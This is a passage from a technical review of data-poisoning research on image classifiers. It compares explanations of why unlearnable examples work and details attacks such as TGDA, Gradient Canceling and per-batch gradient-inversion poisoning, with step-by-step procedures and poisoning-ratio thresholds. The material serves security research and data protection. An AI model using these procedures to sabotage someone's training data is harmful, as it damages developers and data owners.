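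*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* tested the reliance on noise more directly, by moving noise from training images onto randomly chosen clean test images. The trained network predicted the noise's label 99.52% of the time for autoregressive noise, 96.36% for the paper's own method and 88.49% for the neural tangent attack. In these cases the network was classifying the noise and making almost no use of the picture.

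### Adversarial poisoning teaches real features under the wrong labels

Adversarial poisoning adds features that resemble those of real objects from another class. In line with this, Fowl and colleagues found that a network trained on class-targeted poison mixes up the same classes as the network used to craft the poison.

They then relabeled each poisoned image with the class that the crafting network assigned to it, so a dog perturbed to look like a cat was labeled "cat". A ResNet-18 trained on these images reached 78.98% accuracy on clean test images, up from 6.25% with the original labels. Using the crafting network's full list of probabilities as the label gave 75.69%. The images were the same in every case, so the poison had not removed the information the network needed to learn to classify.

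The new labels also carry information about the crafting network, and a network can learn something from another network's labels even when the pictures are unrelated. To measure this effect, Fowl and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on photos of house numbers labelled by the CIFAR-10 crafting network, and it scored 30.19% on CIFAR-10. Imitation can explain part of the recovery, but probably not most of it. The recovery is also incomplete, since the 21% error rate is almost four times the clean rate.

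A further test removed every cat picture from the relabelled training set. The network could still recognise clean cats, because it had learned the label "cat" from perturbed airplanes, the class that this attack moves towards "cat". It failed on frogs, because the perturbed cats had been the only images labelled "frog". It tended to call clean frogs trucks, the label on the perturbed pictures of real frogs. This suggests that the network had learned what frogs look like as well as the features in the noise.

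Under this family of attacks, the network still learns features that are useful on clean images, but it attaches them to the wrong labels. A victim cannot simply undo this by relabelling the data, because the correct labels come from the crafting network, and the victim would need clean data to train such a network.

### Useful features in poisoned networks

In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) asked whether networks also pick up useful features from other kinds of poison. They trained a ResNet-18 on each poisoned dataset for 60 passes and saved the weights after every pass. They froze each saved feature extractor and trained a new last layer on 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images. If the extractor had learned only to detect noise, the new layer should do no better than one trained on top of random weights, which scored 35.97%.

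The table gives the best result for each kind of noise, along with how well a linear classifier fitted the noise alone and the perturbed images. Robust error-minimizing noise is a variant designed to withstand adversarial training.

| Noise | Linear fit to noise alone | Linear fit to perturbed images | Test accuracy with new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.94% | 35.97% (random weights) |
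| Error-minimizing | 100% | 100% | 39.56% |
| Robust error-minimizing | 100% | 77.21% | 41.02% |
| Synthetic perturbations | 100% | 100% | 43.31% |
| Neural tangent attack | 100% | 31.48% | 57.12% |
| Autoregressive | 39.58% | 53.97% | 58.73% |
| Adversarial, class-targeted | 100% | 62.40% | 69.99% |

Networks learned the most useful features from adversarially poisoned data, as the relabelling experiment would suggest, though some of those features may have come from the noise rather than the protected images. Autoregressive noise gives clearer evidence of what the network learned from the images, because the noise contains nothing about real objects and anything learned about them must have come from the images. Features kept improving throughout training with adversarial poisoning and the neural tangent attack, but with autoregressive noise they were best in the first few passes and then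 deteriorated as the network came to rely on the noise.

Error-minimizing noise comes closest to stopping a network from learning useful features, as its designers intended. Networks trained on the sample-wise version learned features barely better than random ones, and those trained on the class-wise version learned slightly worse ones, with 34.09% accuracy. The effect also depends on the network. A vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, learned features at least 7 points better than its own random baseline from every poisoned dataset. GoogLeNet's features were 7 points worse than random after training on error-minimizing noise.

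These results matter more for privacy than for the usefulness of the data. Someone with 5,000 clean images would do better to train a ResNet-18 on them from scratch, which reaches about 82% accuracy, than to repair a poisoned network. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also report the best of the 60 saved networks, which a scraper could not identify without clean test images. But an owner who wants to keep all information about their pictures out of other people's networks cannot take low test accuracy as proof that they have succeeded.

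### Does the shortcut have to be linear?

Autoregressive noise is an exception to the claim that poison must be linearly separable. A linear classifier fits it less well than it fits ordinary photographs, yet a ResNet-18 trained on it had a test accuracy of 13.77%. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues suggest that the noise only has to be simple for the network being trained, as autoregressive noise is for a small convolutional network.

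The noise alone may be linearly separable, but the victim network trains on pictures with the noise added. The neural tangent attack makes images harder for a linear classifier to fit than clean ones (see the table). Robust error-minimizing noise is also perfectly separable, but when it was moved to other pictures, the network predicted the noise's label only 17.97% of the time. This network must rely on something that depends on both the noise and the original image together.

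Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* that poisoning often harms simple networks much less than deep ones. This is further evidence against linear shortcuts as the cause of the damage, since they should harm the networks closest to a linear classifier at least as much as deep ones. A two-layer network reached 56.15% accuracy when trained on clean CIFAR-10, 55.78% with adversarial poisoning and 56.75% with autoregressive noise. The same poisoned data reduced a ResNet-18 to 11.21% and 17.41%, respectively. Error-minimizing noise did hurt the two-layer network, lowering its accuracy to 32.50%.

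These results are consistent with the broad version of the shortcut explanation, which is that when noise predicts the labels, networks often learn it instead of the content of the image. The narrow version, in which the noise must be linearly separable, fits error-minimizing noise and synthetic perturbations but not all poisoning attacks.

### Mutual information

Zhu and colleagues propose a different common factor. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another:

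$$I(Z, Z') = H(Z') - H(Z' \mid Z)$$

$Z$ is the features a network produces for a clean image, and $Z'$ is the features it produces for the perturbed version. $H(Z')$ is the uncertainty about the perturbed features, and $H(Z' \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the clean features are known. The difference $H(Z') - H(Z' \mid Z)$ is zero when the clean features give no information about the perturbed ones.

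Mutual information is hard to estimate for long lists of features, so Zhu and colleagues projected the features onto random lines and averaged the results. The estimate for a ResNet-18 was 0.71 with clean data and 0.67 with random noise. For eight existing attacks, it ranged from 0.56 to 0.64. Across ten kinds of noise, the rank correlation between the fall in mutual information and the fall in accuracy was 0.78, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

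That correlation depends heavily on two of the ten attacks, random noise and Zhu and colleagues' own attack, which rank at opposite ends on both measures. Without them it falls to about 0.57, which could easily be chance with only eight attacks left. Autoregressive noise, for instance, caused the largest fall in mutual information of the eight but only the fifth-largest fall in accuracy.

A better test is to change the mutual information and measure the effect on accuracy. When Zhu and colleagues crafted error-minimizing noise with an added term that lowers mutual information, the estimated mutual information fell from 0.64 to 0.53 and the victim's accuracy fell from 24.17% to 15.62%. Their own attack makes the features of images in the same class more alike, which according to their theory also lowers mutual information. A ResNet-18 trained on data poisoned this way reached 9.95% accuracy.

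These experiments show that mutual information is useful for designing attacks, but they don't settle whether it explains why the attacks work. A network that classifies by noise will produce different features when the noise is absent, so low mutual information may just be another sign of the same failure. The theory doesn't settle the question either. It assumes that features follow bell-shaped distributions and gives an upper limit on the error on clean data. This limit rises as mutual information falls, but the error itself doesn't have to rise with it.

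### The loss landscape, and training on several tasks

Ye, Su and Qian (2025), in *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, looked at the weights instead of the features. The loss landscape is the training loss viewed as a surface over all possible weights. Where the surface is flat, moving the weights hardly changes the loss. Ye and colleagues measure this for the weights $\theta_l$ of each layer:

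$$\text{SAL}(\theta_l) = \max_{\|v\| \le \epsilon} \big| L(\theta_l + v) - L(\theta_l) \big|$$

The unlearnable distance is the average number of learnable weights during poisoned training divided by the number during clean training. Weights are scored by the largest change in loss that a small shift $v$ in their layer can cause, and they count as learnable if they score above a threshold set using clean training. A distance near zero means that few weights still affect the loss.

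For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the distance was 0.187 with error-minimizing noise and 1.639 with adversarial poisoning. Ye and colleagues conclude that adversarial poisoning does not make data unlearnable, because the network keeps learning the wrong things. Fowl and colleagues' relabelling results also suggest this. The low value for error-minimizing noise is consistent with the poor features that networks learn from it.

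The measure is less reliable in other settings. On 100 ImageNet classes, four of the five attacks tested besides adversarial poisoning had distances above 1, although the networks scored 5% or less. On a vision transformer, Ye and colleagues report 1.573 for error-minimizing noise and 0.584 for adversarial poisoning, which would reverse the order. But the second figure seems to come from dividing by ResNet-18's clean count. It would be about 1.69 with the transformer's own count, so the measure barely distinguishes the two attacks on that network.

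Like a small gradient, a flat loss surface could be a result of the shortcut rather than a separate mechanism. Noise that is very easy to learn lets a network classify its training images with a wide margin, so the loss stays low when the weights change slightly.

Ye and colleagues trained one network to classify scenes, find key points, estimate depth and divide images into regions, using Taskonomy, a collection of pictures annotated for many tasks. Poisoned images did little more harm than random noise on any of the tasks, including scene classification. They attribute this partly to conflicts between the tasks, which pull the same weights in different directions, and partly to the fragility of the poisoning noise.

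Another reason, if the shortcut explanation is right, is that noise marking a picture as "kitchen" does not help the network predict how far away each pixel is, so it has to learn features from the picture itself. It can then use those features to classify the scene. On this reading, the pictures were always learnable, and the poison worked only when predicting a single label was enough to bring the loss down.

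### Induced linearity

*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* proposes that poison makes a deep network behave more like a linear one, which limits what it can learn. The paper measures this with a one-step adversarial attack, which shifts every pixel of a test image by a fixed amount in whichever direction raises the loss. The attack chooses these directions using the gradient at the original image. For a linear model, that gradient stays accurate however far the pixels move, so a more linear network should lose more accuracy under the attack.

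The paper compared networks trained on half clean and half poisoned data with networks trained on the clean half alone. With a shift of 1/255, the paper's own poison increased the drop in accuracy from 28.0 to 44.4 points. All eight kinds of poison increased the drop, by 9.6 to 25.4 points.

But a network can be vulnerable to small changes without being linear. If it relies on faint patterns, other faint patterns will easily mislead it, however complicated its response to them is. For example, autoregressive noise is the only noise in the table above that a linear classifier cannot separate, yet it produced one of the largest extra drops, at 25.2 points. Zhu and colleagues also found that linear classifiers trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 still scored over 30% on clean images, so becoming more linear would not by itself push a deep network down to 10%.

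### How to tell the explanations apart

The newer accounts overlap despite their different names. All of them are compatible with a network that relies on label-specific noise. Zhu and colleagues also found that the network's features for images of the same class become more alike, and *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* reports the same for the gradients those images produce. The accounts disagree about which property causes the damage and which ones only accompany it.

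None of these papers varies one property while holding the others fixed. A researcher could make several sets of noise that are equally strong and that a ResNet-18 learns equally fast, but vary how well a linear classifier can separate the perturbed images. Linear separability would be incidental if all the sets did the same damage. If the more separable sets did more damage, the linear accounts would gain support, especially if the victim networks' outputs also followed a linear approximation more closely. Checking the fit of that approximation would measure linearity more directly than an adversarial attack does.

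The same training runs could test the other two accounts. If a loss of mutual information causes the failure, mutual information should fall before clean accuracy does. Noise that keeps it high should also do little harm, even when the network can predict every label from the noise. To test the loss-landscape account, the researcher would compare poisoned and clean networks at the same training loss. If the poisoned network's loss surface were still flatter, easy noise alone would not explain the failure. Retraining the last layer on clean images at each stage would then show whether the flat layers had failed to learn useful features or the old last layer was not using them.

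## Can a small share of poisoned data do the same?

Noise ruins training when it predicts the label of every image. If some images are clean, the network can still fit the poisoned ones through their noise, but its loss on the clean ones stays high until it learns what the objects look like. The clean images therefore keep providing a useful gradient after the poisoned ones contribute little to it.

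### Perturbing only part of the data

Fowl and colleagues tested this with adversarial poisoning in their June 2021 paper. They left 10% to 80% of the training images clean and perturbed the rest within the usual bound of 8/255. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on the clean images alone.

| Clean share | CIFAR-10, clean images only | CIFAR-10, with poisoned images | ImageNet, clean images only | ImageNet, with poisoned images |
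|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.30% | 85.34% | 45.18% | 47.81% |
| 20% | 87.90% | 88.23% | 53.48% | 54.24% |
| 50% | 92.48% | 92.20% | 62.79% | 61.20% |
| 80% | 93.90% | 93.65% | 64.65% | 63.95% |

A saboteur who perturbs part of the data does little more harm than one who deletes it. Poisoning a fifth of CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy from 94.56% to 93.65%, and removing those images would have lowered it to 93.90%. When clean images are scarce, a data owner's poisoned images can still help training slightly. With 10% of CIFAR-10 clean, adding the 45,000 poisoned images raised accuracy by 3 points, though 5,000 more clean images would have raised it by 5.6.

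It also matters which images stay clean. In a face-recognition test, Fowl and colleagues perturbed the photos of the people they wanted to protect and left everyone else's alone. Accuracy on the protected people fell from 86% to 8%, compared with 16% for error-minimizing noise. The network had plenty of clean photos, but none of the protected people. Someone whose friends post unperturbed photos of them would probably get much less protection.

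### Following the test loss through retraining

An attacker who can only inject points has to counteract the clean data, which stays intact, and wrong labels alone do very little. Lu and colleagues (2022) report that label flipping at a poisoning ratio of 100% lowered the accuracy of two small MNIST networks by 0.1 points or less. To do more damage, the attacker needs to know how each point will change the trained weights.

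Their attack, Total Gradient Descent Ascent (TGDA), returns to the two-level problem and the formula for how a minimum shifts when the data change. Putting that formula into the derivative of the test loss gives

$$\frac{dL_{\text{test}}}{dP} = -\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial P}\nabla_w L_{\text{train}}\right)^{\!\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla_w L_{\text{test}}$$

This is the total derivative, which includes the effect of the poison $P$ on the weights. TGDA avoids inverting the huge matrix $H$ by solving $Hv = \nabla_w L_{\text{test}}$ for the vector $v$. The standard conjugate gradient method improves a guess for $v$ step by step, and each step only requires the product of $H$ with one vector, which software can compute without writing out $H$.

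The attacker also doesn't optimise the poisoned images one at a time. A second network, the generator, produces them all:

1. Train a classifier on the clean data, and train the generator to reproduce the images it receives.
2. Give the generator a small part of the clean training set, with labels. Its outputs are the poisoned images, which keep those labels.
3. Use the total derivative to change the generator slightly, so that the classifier's loss on held-out clean images rises.
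4. Train the classifier for 20 updates on the clean and poisoned images together.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 200 passes over the data.

To measure the damage, Lu and colleagues trained a new classifier from scratch on the clean data combined with the final poison. At a 3% poisoning ratio, the error rate roughly doubled, from 0.87% to 1.98% for a small convolutional network on MNIST and from 5.05% to 10.59% for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, but both classifiers remained usable.

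These were large effects for the time. The earlier attack by Muñoz-González and colleagues took 2,153 hours, about three months, to lower the same MNIST network's accuracy by 0.09 points. TGDA took 75 hours. It was still slow on ResNet-18, where Lu and colleagues had to split the dataset into eight parts and run the attack for 162 hours on eight graphics processors.

The attacker needs the clean training data and a model to craft the poison against. Poison made against the convolutional network lowered a logistic regression model's accuracy by 3.22 points, more than the 2.79 points from poison made for that model. Poison made against the logistic regression model lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by only 0.27 points. Lu and colleagues had hoped for accuracy losses far larger than the share of poisoned data, as researchers had achieved on simpler problems, but they acknowledge that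 TGDA falls short of this.

### Overwriting the weights

TGDA's modest results could mean that a small share of poison cannot do much harm, or just that the attack is poor at finding harmful points. One way to investigate is to work out how much damage an attacker could do by editing the weights directly, without poisoning any data.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks*, studied such edits to a network's weights, which they call parameter corruption. If an attacker adds a small change $a$ to the weights, the loss changes by approximately $a \cdot g$, where $g$ is the gradient. If no weight may move by more than a fixed amount, the attacker raises the loss most by moving every weight by that full amount in the opposite direction to a training step, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative.

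The effect of changing a network's weights depends heavily on the direction of the change. A ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10 kept its accuracy of 94.3% when each weight moved by 0.001 at random, but its accuracy fell to 36.1% when the weights moved by the same amount along the signs of the gradient. A random direction in a space with millions of dimensions is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so a random change usually has little effect on the loss.

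Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, compared this kind of corruption with TGDA on MNIST, measuring how far each attack moved the weights relative to their original size. TGDA moved the convolutional network's weights by 0.74 and lowered its accuracy by 1.11 points. Direct corruption moved them by only 0.5 but lowered accuracy by 24.78 points. So TGDA changed the weights a lot, but mostly in ways that did not affect the predictions.

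Random corruption can, however, do more damage than gradient-based corruption. When Lu and colleagues limited the relative change to 0.1, random corruption lowered the same network's accuracy by 27.13 points and gradient-based corruption by only 0.44, the reverse of what Sun and colleagues had found. An attacker looking for bad weights may therefore want to try several methods.

### Gradient Canceling

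An attacker who can edit the victim's weights has no need for poison. But the edited weights can serve as a target, and the attacker can then look for data that would lead ordinary training to them. Gradient Canceling, the attack in Lu and colleagues' 2023 paper, works like this:

1. Train a network on clean data and corrupt its weights directly until it classifies badly. Call the result $w$.
2. Compute the average gradient of the clean training data at $w$. It stays fixed from here on.
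3. Copy a random sample of clean training images, with their labels, as the first version of the poison.
4. Compute the poison's average gradient at $w$, and add it to the clean gradient in proportion to the number of points.
5. Change the poison's pixels so that the length of this sum shrinks, and repeat from step 4. Lu and colleagues ran 1,000 rounds.
6. Inject the finished poison into the clean data. The victim trains on everything from scratch.

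With $\rho$ for the poisoning ratio, the aim is

$$g_{\text{clean}}(w) + \rho\; g_{\text{poison}}(w) = 0$$

At a ratio of 3%, the average poison gradient has to point in the opposite direction to the average clean gradient and be 33 times as long. Gradient Canceling has to match both direction and length, whereas gradient alignment matches only direction.

Unlike TensorClog, Gradient Canceling doesn't shrink the gradient at the victim's starting weights. The victim trains as usual, and the gradient vanishes only at weights that perform poorly.

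A zero gradient at $w$ does not guarantee training ends there. Logistic regression has a convex loss, so any point with zero gradient is a minimum. But a deep network's loss can have zero gradient at many sets of weights, some of them good, and training from random starting weights may lead to one other than $w$. Lu and colleagues therefore judged the attack by retraining the victim and measuring its accuracy.

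### How much poison does a target require?

For some models, no poison can cancel the clean gradient at a given $w$ unless there is enough of it. The argument is easiest to follow for logistic regression with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Multiply each image by its label and call the result $\tilde{x}$. The model is right about a point when its score $t = w \cdot \tilde{x}$ is positive, and more confident the larger $t$ is. The loss and its gradient are

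$$L = \log(1+e^{-t}), \qquad \nabla_w L = -\frac{\tilde{x}}{1+e^{t}}$$

If the clean and poison gradients cancel, they also cancel along the direction of $w$. Taking the inner product of each gradient with $w$ turns the condition on vectors into one on single numbers:

$$\langle w,\, g_{\text{clean}}\rangle \;=\; \rho \times \text{average over the poison of } \frac{t}{1+e^{t}}$$

The left side is the alignment between the target weights and the clean gradient. A positive alignment means that the clean data pull the weights back towards zero, so the poison must push them outwards. The right side shows how hard each poisoned point can push. The function $t/(1+e^t)$ is highest at $t \approx 1.28$, where it equals about 0.28. No poisoned point can contribute more, so

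$$\rho \;\ge\; \frac{\langle w,\, g_{\text{clean}}\rangle}{0.28}$$

Making the poisoned images brighter or stranger does not avoid this limit. Scaling up a poisoned image raises its score, but it also makes the model more confident about that image, and the prediction error shrinks faster than the score grows.

Suppose the alignment is 0.014. The threshold is 0.014/0.28 = 0.05, so the attacker needs one poisoned image for every 20 clean ones, or 2,500 for 50,000 clean images. An attacker with a 3% budget cannot make training settle at this $w$, whatever the poisoned images look like.

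If there is no limit on pixel values, 5% is also enough. The attacker can set every $\tilde{x}$ to the clean gradient multiplied by about 91. Each point then has a score of 91 × 0.014 ≈ 1.28, the score at which its push is strongest. Because the poisoned gradients lie exactly along the clean gradient, they cancel it in every direction, not only along $w$. If this $\tilde{x}$ would not be a valid image, the attacker has to use other points and may need more of them.

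Lu and colleagues checked the formula on a toy dataset of 200 points in two dimensions. A logistic regression model trained on clean data had 100% accuracy, and every target they tried had 0%. Gradient Canceling lowered accuracy to 0% only when the poisoning ratio reached the computed threshold. The match was looser in higher dimensions, which they attribute mainly to the difficulty of optimising the poison.

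### Least squares has no threshold

Least-squares regression, which predicts a number instead of a class, does not have this protection. Its loss is $\frac{1}{2}(y - w \cdot x)^2$ and its gradient is $(w \cdot x - y)\,x$. The error grows without limit as $y$ moves away from the prediction, so an attacker can make the gradient from a single point as large as they like.

With a single feature, the attacker can set $x = 1$ and

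$$y = w + \frac{g_{\text{clean}}}{\rho}$$

The poison gradient is then $w - y = -g_{\text{clean}}/\rho$, which cancels the clean gradient for any ratio $\rho$ above zero. Halving the amount of poison only doubles how far $y$ must be from the prediction. In Lu and colleagues' experiments on two-dimensional data, the poison points likewise ended up farther from the clean points when there were fewer of them relative to the clean data.

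The difference comes from the loss. In logistic regression, a point that the model already classifies correctly with a high score has almost no influence. Under squared error, a distant point always has a large influence, which is why a few extreme measurements can ruin a fitted line. Limiting the values of $x$ and $y$ would restore some protection.

### The threshold protects weights, not accuracy

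The threshold for one set of weights does not measure how much poison an attacker needs to cause harm. In an example with three training points, Lu and colleagues show that doubling the weights requires a poisoning ratio of 67%, although it makes the model twice as confident without changing any of its predictions.

Halving all the weights of a logistic regression model leaves its decisions unchanged but lowers the threshold. The threshold approaches zero as the weights do, so an attacker can aim for a model that makes wrong predictions with little confidence. For one MNIST target, halving the weights lowered the estimated threshold from 115% to 54%. At a 3% poisoning ratio, the attack using the halved weights lowered the victim model's accuracy by 44.11 points, compared with 22.97 for the original target.

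With a poisoning ratio of 100%, the attack using the halved target lowered accuracy by 79.55 points, whereas the target weights themselves would have lowered it by 70.87. The attack therefore worked even though the victim must have ended up with weights different from the target.

The threshold is also less exact for networks with many classes. For ten classes, the proven formula divides by about 1.10 instead of 0.28, which cuts the threshold to about a quarter. Lu and colleagues used 0.28 throughout their main comparison because it predicted the results better, but it does not give a strict limit. On MNIST, TGDA produced logistic regression weights at a ratio of 100%, even though the estimated threshold for those weights was 233% using 0.28. The proven formula gives about 59%, which is consistent with that result.

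For deep networks, the proven threshold is only a minimum requirement because it is based on the gradient of the last layer. At a stationary point, the gradients of all the earlier layers must be zero as well.

### What Gradient Canceling achieved

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the victims lost. The target column gives the drop in accuracy from using the corrupted weights directly. The thresholds use the constant 0.28. TinyImageNet has 100,000 training images.

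| Dataset and model | Clean accuracy | Target | Threshold | Gradient Canceling, 3% | 10% | 100% | TGDA, 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.35% | 70.87 | 115% | 22.97 | 63.83 | 67.01 | 2.79 |
| MNIST, three-layer network | 98.04% | 20.03 | 248% | 6.10 | 9.77 | 12.05 | 1.50 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 99.13% | 24.78 | 98% | 9.55 | 20.10 | 23.80 | 1.11 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.95% | 21.69 | 129% | 13.73 | 16.40 | 18.33 | 5.54 |
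| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 66.65% | 24.77 | 108% | 13.22 | 16.11 | 20.15 | 4.42 |

At a 3% ratio, Gradient Canceling did two to nine times as much damage as TGDA, so TGDA had fallen well short of the damage possible. When Lu and colleagues raised the ratio to the threshold, the victims' loss of accuracy was 92% to 98% of what the target weights would have caused. But a 3% ratio, far below the threshold, already caused more than half of that loss on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. Whether the victim can settle at one particular $w$ changes abruptly at the threshold, but accuracy falls much more gradually as the ratio rises.

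The comparison also includes gradient alignment, which did serious harm when it perturbed every image. As injected poison, it lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy by 6.01 points at a ratio of 3% and by 9.80 points at 100%. Controlling the gradient's direction is much less effective when the clean data remain in the training set.

These are strong results for injected data, but the ResNet-18 still classified 81% of images correctly at a 3% ratio, about as many as a standard network did after the exact-gradient attack by Engstrom and colleagues. That attack replaced images instead of adding them, but the difference seems to matter little. With Gradient Canceling at 3%, replacing randomly chosen images lowered the MNIST convolutional network's accuracy by 9.62 points, and adding poisoned images lowered it by 9.55.

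The MNIST figures depend on poisoned images with pixel values outside the normal range. Each poisoned image must have a very large gradient to balance those of dozens of clean images, and extreme pixel values are an easy way to produce one. When Lu and colleagues clipped the poison to the range of the clean data, the damage fell from 9.55 to 5.87 points for the convolutional network at a 3% ratio, and from 63.83 to 26.77 points for logistic regression at 10%. An attacker who submits ordinary image files can't exceed the normal pixel range, so the clipped results are more realistic, and the damage is still well above TGDA's.

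The attacker must also know the victim's architecture and have the clean training data, which Lu and colleagues acknowledge is often unrealistic. However, most of the targets in the table were poorly suited to a small budget. Lu and colleagues recommend that the attacker prepare several targets of different strengths, discard those whose thresholds exceed the budget, and keep only those whose gradients the poison can nearly cancel. The attacker then picks the remaining target that does the most damage on held-out data. Halving the convolutional network's target weights raised the damage at 3% from 9.55 to 12.03 points, which suggests that better targets exist.

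### New poison at every update

All of these attackers deliver their poison once, before training begins. In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi (2025) let the attacker respond to the victim at every update. They reduced a network's accuracy to the level of random guessing by poisoning only 1% of each batch.

The idea comes from distributed learning, in which many machines compute gradients and send them to a server that averages them. Researchers already knew that a malicious machine could destroy a model by sending arbitrary numbers instead of a real gradient. Bouaziz and colleagues asked whether an attacker who can only send images could do the same. They used gradient inversion, a technique that privacy researchers had developed to reconstruct private training images from their gradients. Here there is no original image to recover,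 and there may be no image that produces exactly the gradient the attacker wants.

At each update, the attacker does the following:

1. Read the victim's current weights.
2. Compute gradients at those weights on a separate set of images from the same source as the victim's data, because the victim's own batch is hidden.
3. Work out a malicious gradient.
4. Adjust the pixels of the poisoned images until their gradient resembles the malicious one, keeping every pixel within the valid range.
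5. Add the images to the victim's batch.

Bouaziz and colleagues tried three malicious gradients. The first reverses the average gradient of the batch, so that training increases the victim's loss instead of reducing it. The second makes the average perpendicular to the clean gradient, which should stall training. The third, "Little is Enough", starts from the clean gradient and lowers every entry by a multiple of how much that entry normally varies between images.

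The "Little is Enough" gradient made training diverge in three of four runs when poison made up 1% of the batch. The victim in those runs was a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with plain stochastic gradient descent. With the same share of poison, the other two gradients at most slowed training slightly.

None of the three attacks destroyed a network that trained with Adam, which rescales gradients and so prevents sudden large steps, but they did slow its training. Without poison, the network reached its best accuracy of 67.1% after four passes over the data. With 20% poison, it needed 17 to 34 passes and peaked at 61% to 63%. The extra passes cost a victim who pays for computing time, but the attacker has to supply a fifth of every batch. Attackers who could send arbitrary gradients reduced the same network to chance accuracy with 1% poison, even against Adam, so the attack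 is weaker when it has to work through images.

Bouaziz and colleagues call their set-up a worst case that is impractical for now. The attacker knows the current weights, the update rule and how the victim combines gradients. They also have suitable images of their own and can place new poison in every batch. In federated learning, where participants train a shared model on their own devices, a participant may see the weights regularly. But participants usually send gradients or updated weights, so an attacker could send a malicious gradient without turning it into images.

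The 1% figure also understates how much poison the attacker makes, because it is the share of each batch and the attacker makes new images for every batch. Over the 50 passes of a full training run, the attacker would create about half as many poisoned images as there are clean ones. An attacker limited to a fixed dataset with a 1% ratio has far fewer images, and each must work at every stage of training.

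### Does the 1% result contradict the threshold?

The threshold means that a small share of poison cannot hold a model at certain bad weights, yet Bouaziz and colleagues destroyed a model with 1% poisoned data. The two findings are compatible because the threshold applies to weights where training on a fixed dataset can settle. In their experiment, the data changed at every update, and in the runs that diverged, the weights never settled.

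A logistic regression model with one weight shows the difference. Suppose every clean point has $\tilde{x} = 1$, so any positive weight classifies all of them correctly. The weight starts at 1, the learning rate is 1, and 1% of the batch is poison with $\tilde{x} = -200$. The model misclassifies the poison with high confidence, so each poison point has a gradient of about 200. The gradient averaged over the whole batch is still large enough that one update moves the weight from 1 to −0.73, and the model then misclassifies every clean point.

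No fixed 1% of poison could hold the weight at −0.73, because the alignment there is about 0.50, which puts the threshold at roughly 178%. Two updates on clean data alone would make the weight positive again, but poison in every batch can make it negative again each time. The limit of 0.28 applies only to how strongly a point can push the weights away from zero. Pushes towards zero have no such limit, and a large enough step carries the weights past it.

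With a much smaller learning rate, training on the same poisoned data would settle at a weight of about −0.0055. At that weight, the model also misclassifies every clean point, though with very little confidence. The threshold in this case is just under 1%. Under the theory, a small share of poison can do great harm even in a fixed dataset, provided the poisoned values can be 200 times as large as the clean ones.

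Images don't allow such values. Bouaziz and colleagues kept their pixels within the normal range and found that the attack weakened as they tightened the limits, for example by requiring each poisoned image to stay close to a real one. Unlike a one-weight model, a deep network can produce large gradients from ordinary pixel values, so the one-weight example does not show how much harm fixed poison in 1% of the data could do to a real network. Bouaziz and colleagues leave open how well their attack would work if the attacker had to estimate the victim's weights or could renew the poison only a few times.

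## What happens when the victim starts from a pretrained network?

Developers often start from a pretrained network because it needs far fewer labelled pictures. TensorClog targets that case, but most attacks that ruin training from scratch do much less damage to a network that already recognises objects. How much less depends on which weights the victim trains: only those of a new last layer (linear-head training), all of them (full fine-tuning), or those of some blocks while the rest stay frozen.

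### Injected poison and a frozen extractor

In 2024, Lu and colleagues attacked the training of a linear head on top of a pretrained feature extractor. Their attacker is white-box, with access to the clean training data, the extractor's weights and the victim's training procedure. The extractor is trustworthy, and the attacker poisons only the data used to train the head.

They tested two extractors, both pretrained with contrastive learning. This method needs no labels and trains a network to give similar features to two altered copies of the same picture, and different features to different pictures. One extractor was a ResNet-18 pretrained on the CIFAR-10 images. With a last layer trained on clean, labelled CIFAR-10, it scored 89.71%. The other, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, scored 93.03% on CIFAR-10.

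Gradient Canceling should suit this setting because it only has to make the last layer's gradient vanish. The loss is also convex in that layer's weights, so training cannot end at a better minimum. At a 3% poisoning ratio, the attack lowered accuracy by 29.54 points on the first extractor and 39.35 on the second, compared with 13.73 points on a ResNet-18 trained from scratch.

But the poisoned images looked like pure noise, with values about 100 times the normal range for the first extractor and 290 times for the second, so any check on the data would catch them. When Lu and colleagues clipped the pixels to the normal range and added a penalty for differing from a real picture, the damage shrank to 2.50 and 4.40 points. Even when the attacker injected as many images as the clean set contained, the damage was only 14 to 17 points.

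### Choosing the features first

Lu and colleagues suspected that the constrained problem was too hard to solve in one go, so they split it into three stages:

1. Choose target weights for the last layer by corrupting it directly, as in ordinary Gradient Canceling.
2. Apply Gradient Canceling to the clean images' features instead of their pixels, which gives a set of poisoned features.
3. Look for images that produce those features and still resemble real pictures.

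The second stage works almost perfectly. If an attacker could inject features directly, 3% of them would do as much damage as the corrupted weights. But a real attacker has to submit images, and the third stage loses most of the effect.

Lu and colleagues tried two ways of getting from features to images. One trains a decoder, a second network that turns features back into pictures. To produce sharp images, the decoder also needs intermediate features from a clean picture, and these largely determine what it draws. The other, feature matching, adjusts the pixels of an image $x'$ to minimise

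$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|f(x')-\zeta\|^2 + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\|x'-x\|^2$$

Here $f$ is the extractor, $\zeta$ is the features from the second stage, and $x$ is a clean training image. A larger $\beta$ keeps the result closer to $x$. The idea comes from the feature collision attack in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, but uses $\zeta$ instead of a test image's features. For each $\zeta$, the attacker starts from the clean image whose features are closest to $\zeta$ and keeps that image's label.

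The table shows how much each attack lowered accuracy, in points, at a 3% poisoning ratio. "Outliers" are poisoned images with values beyond the normal range.

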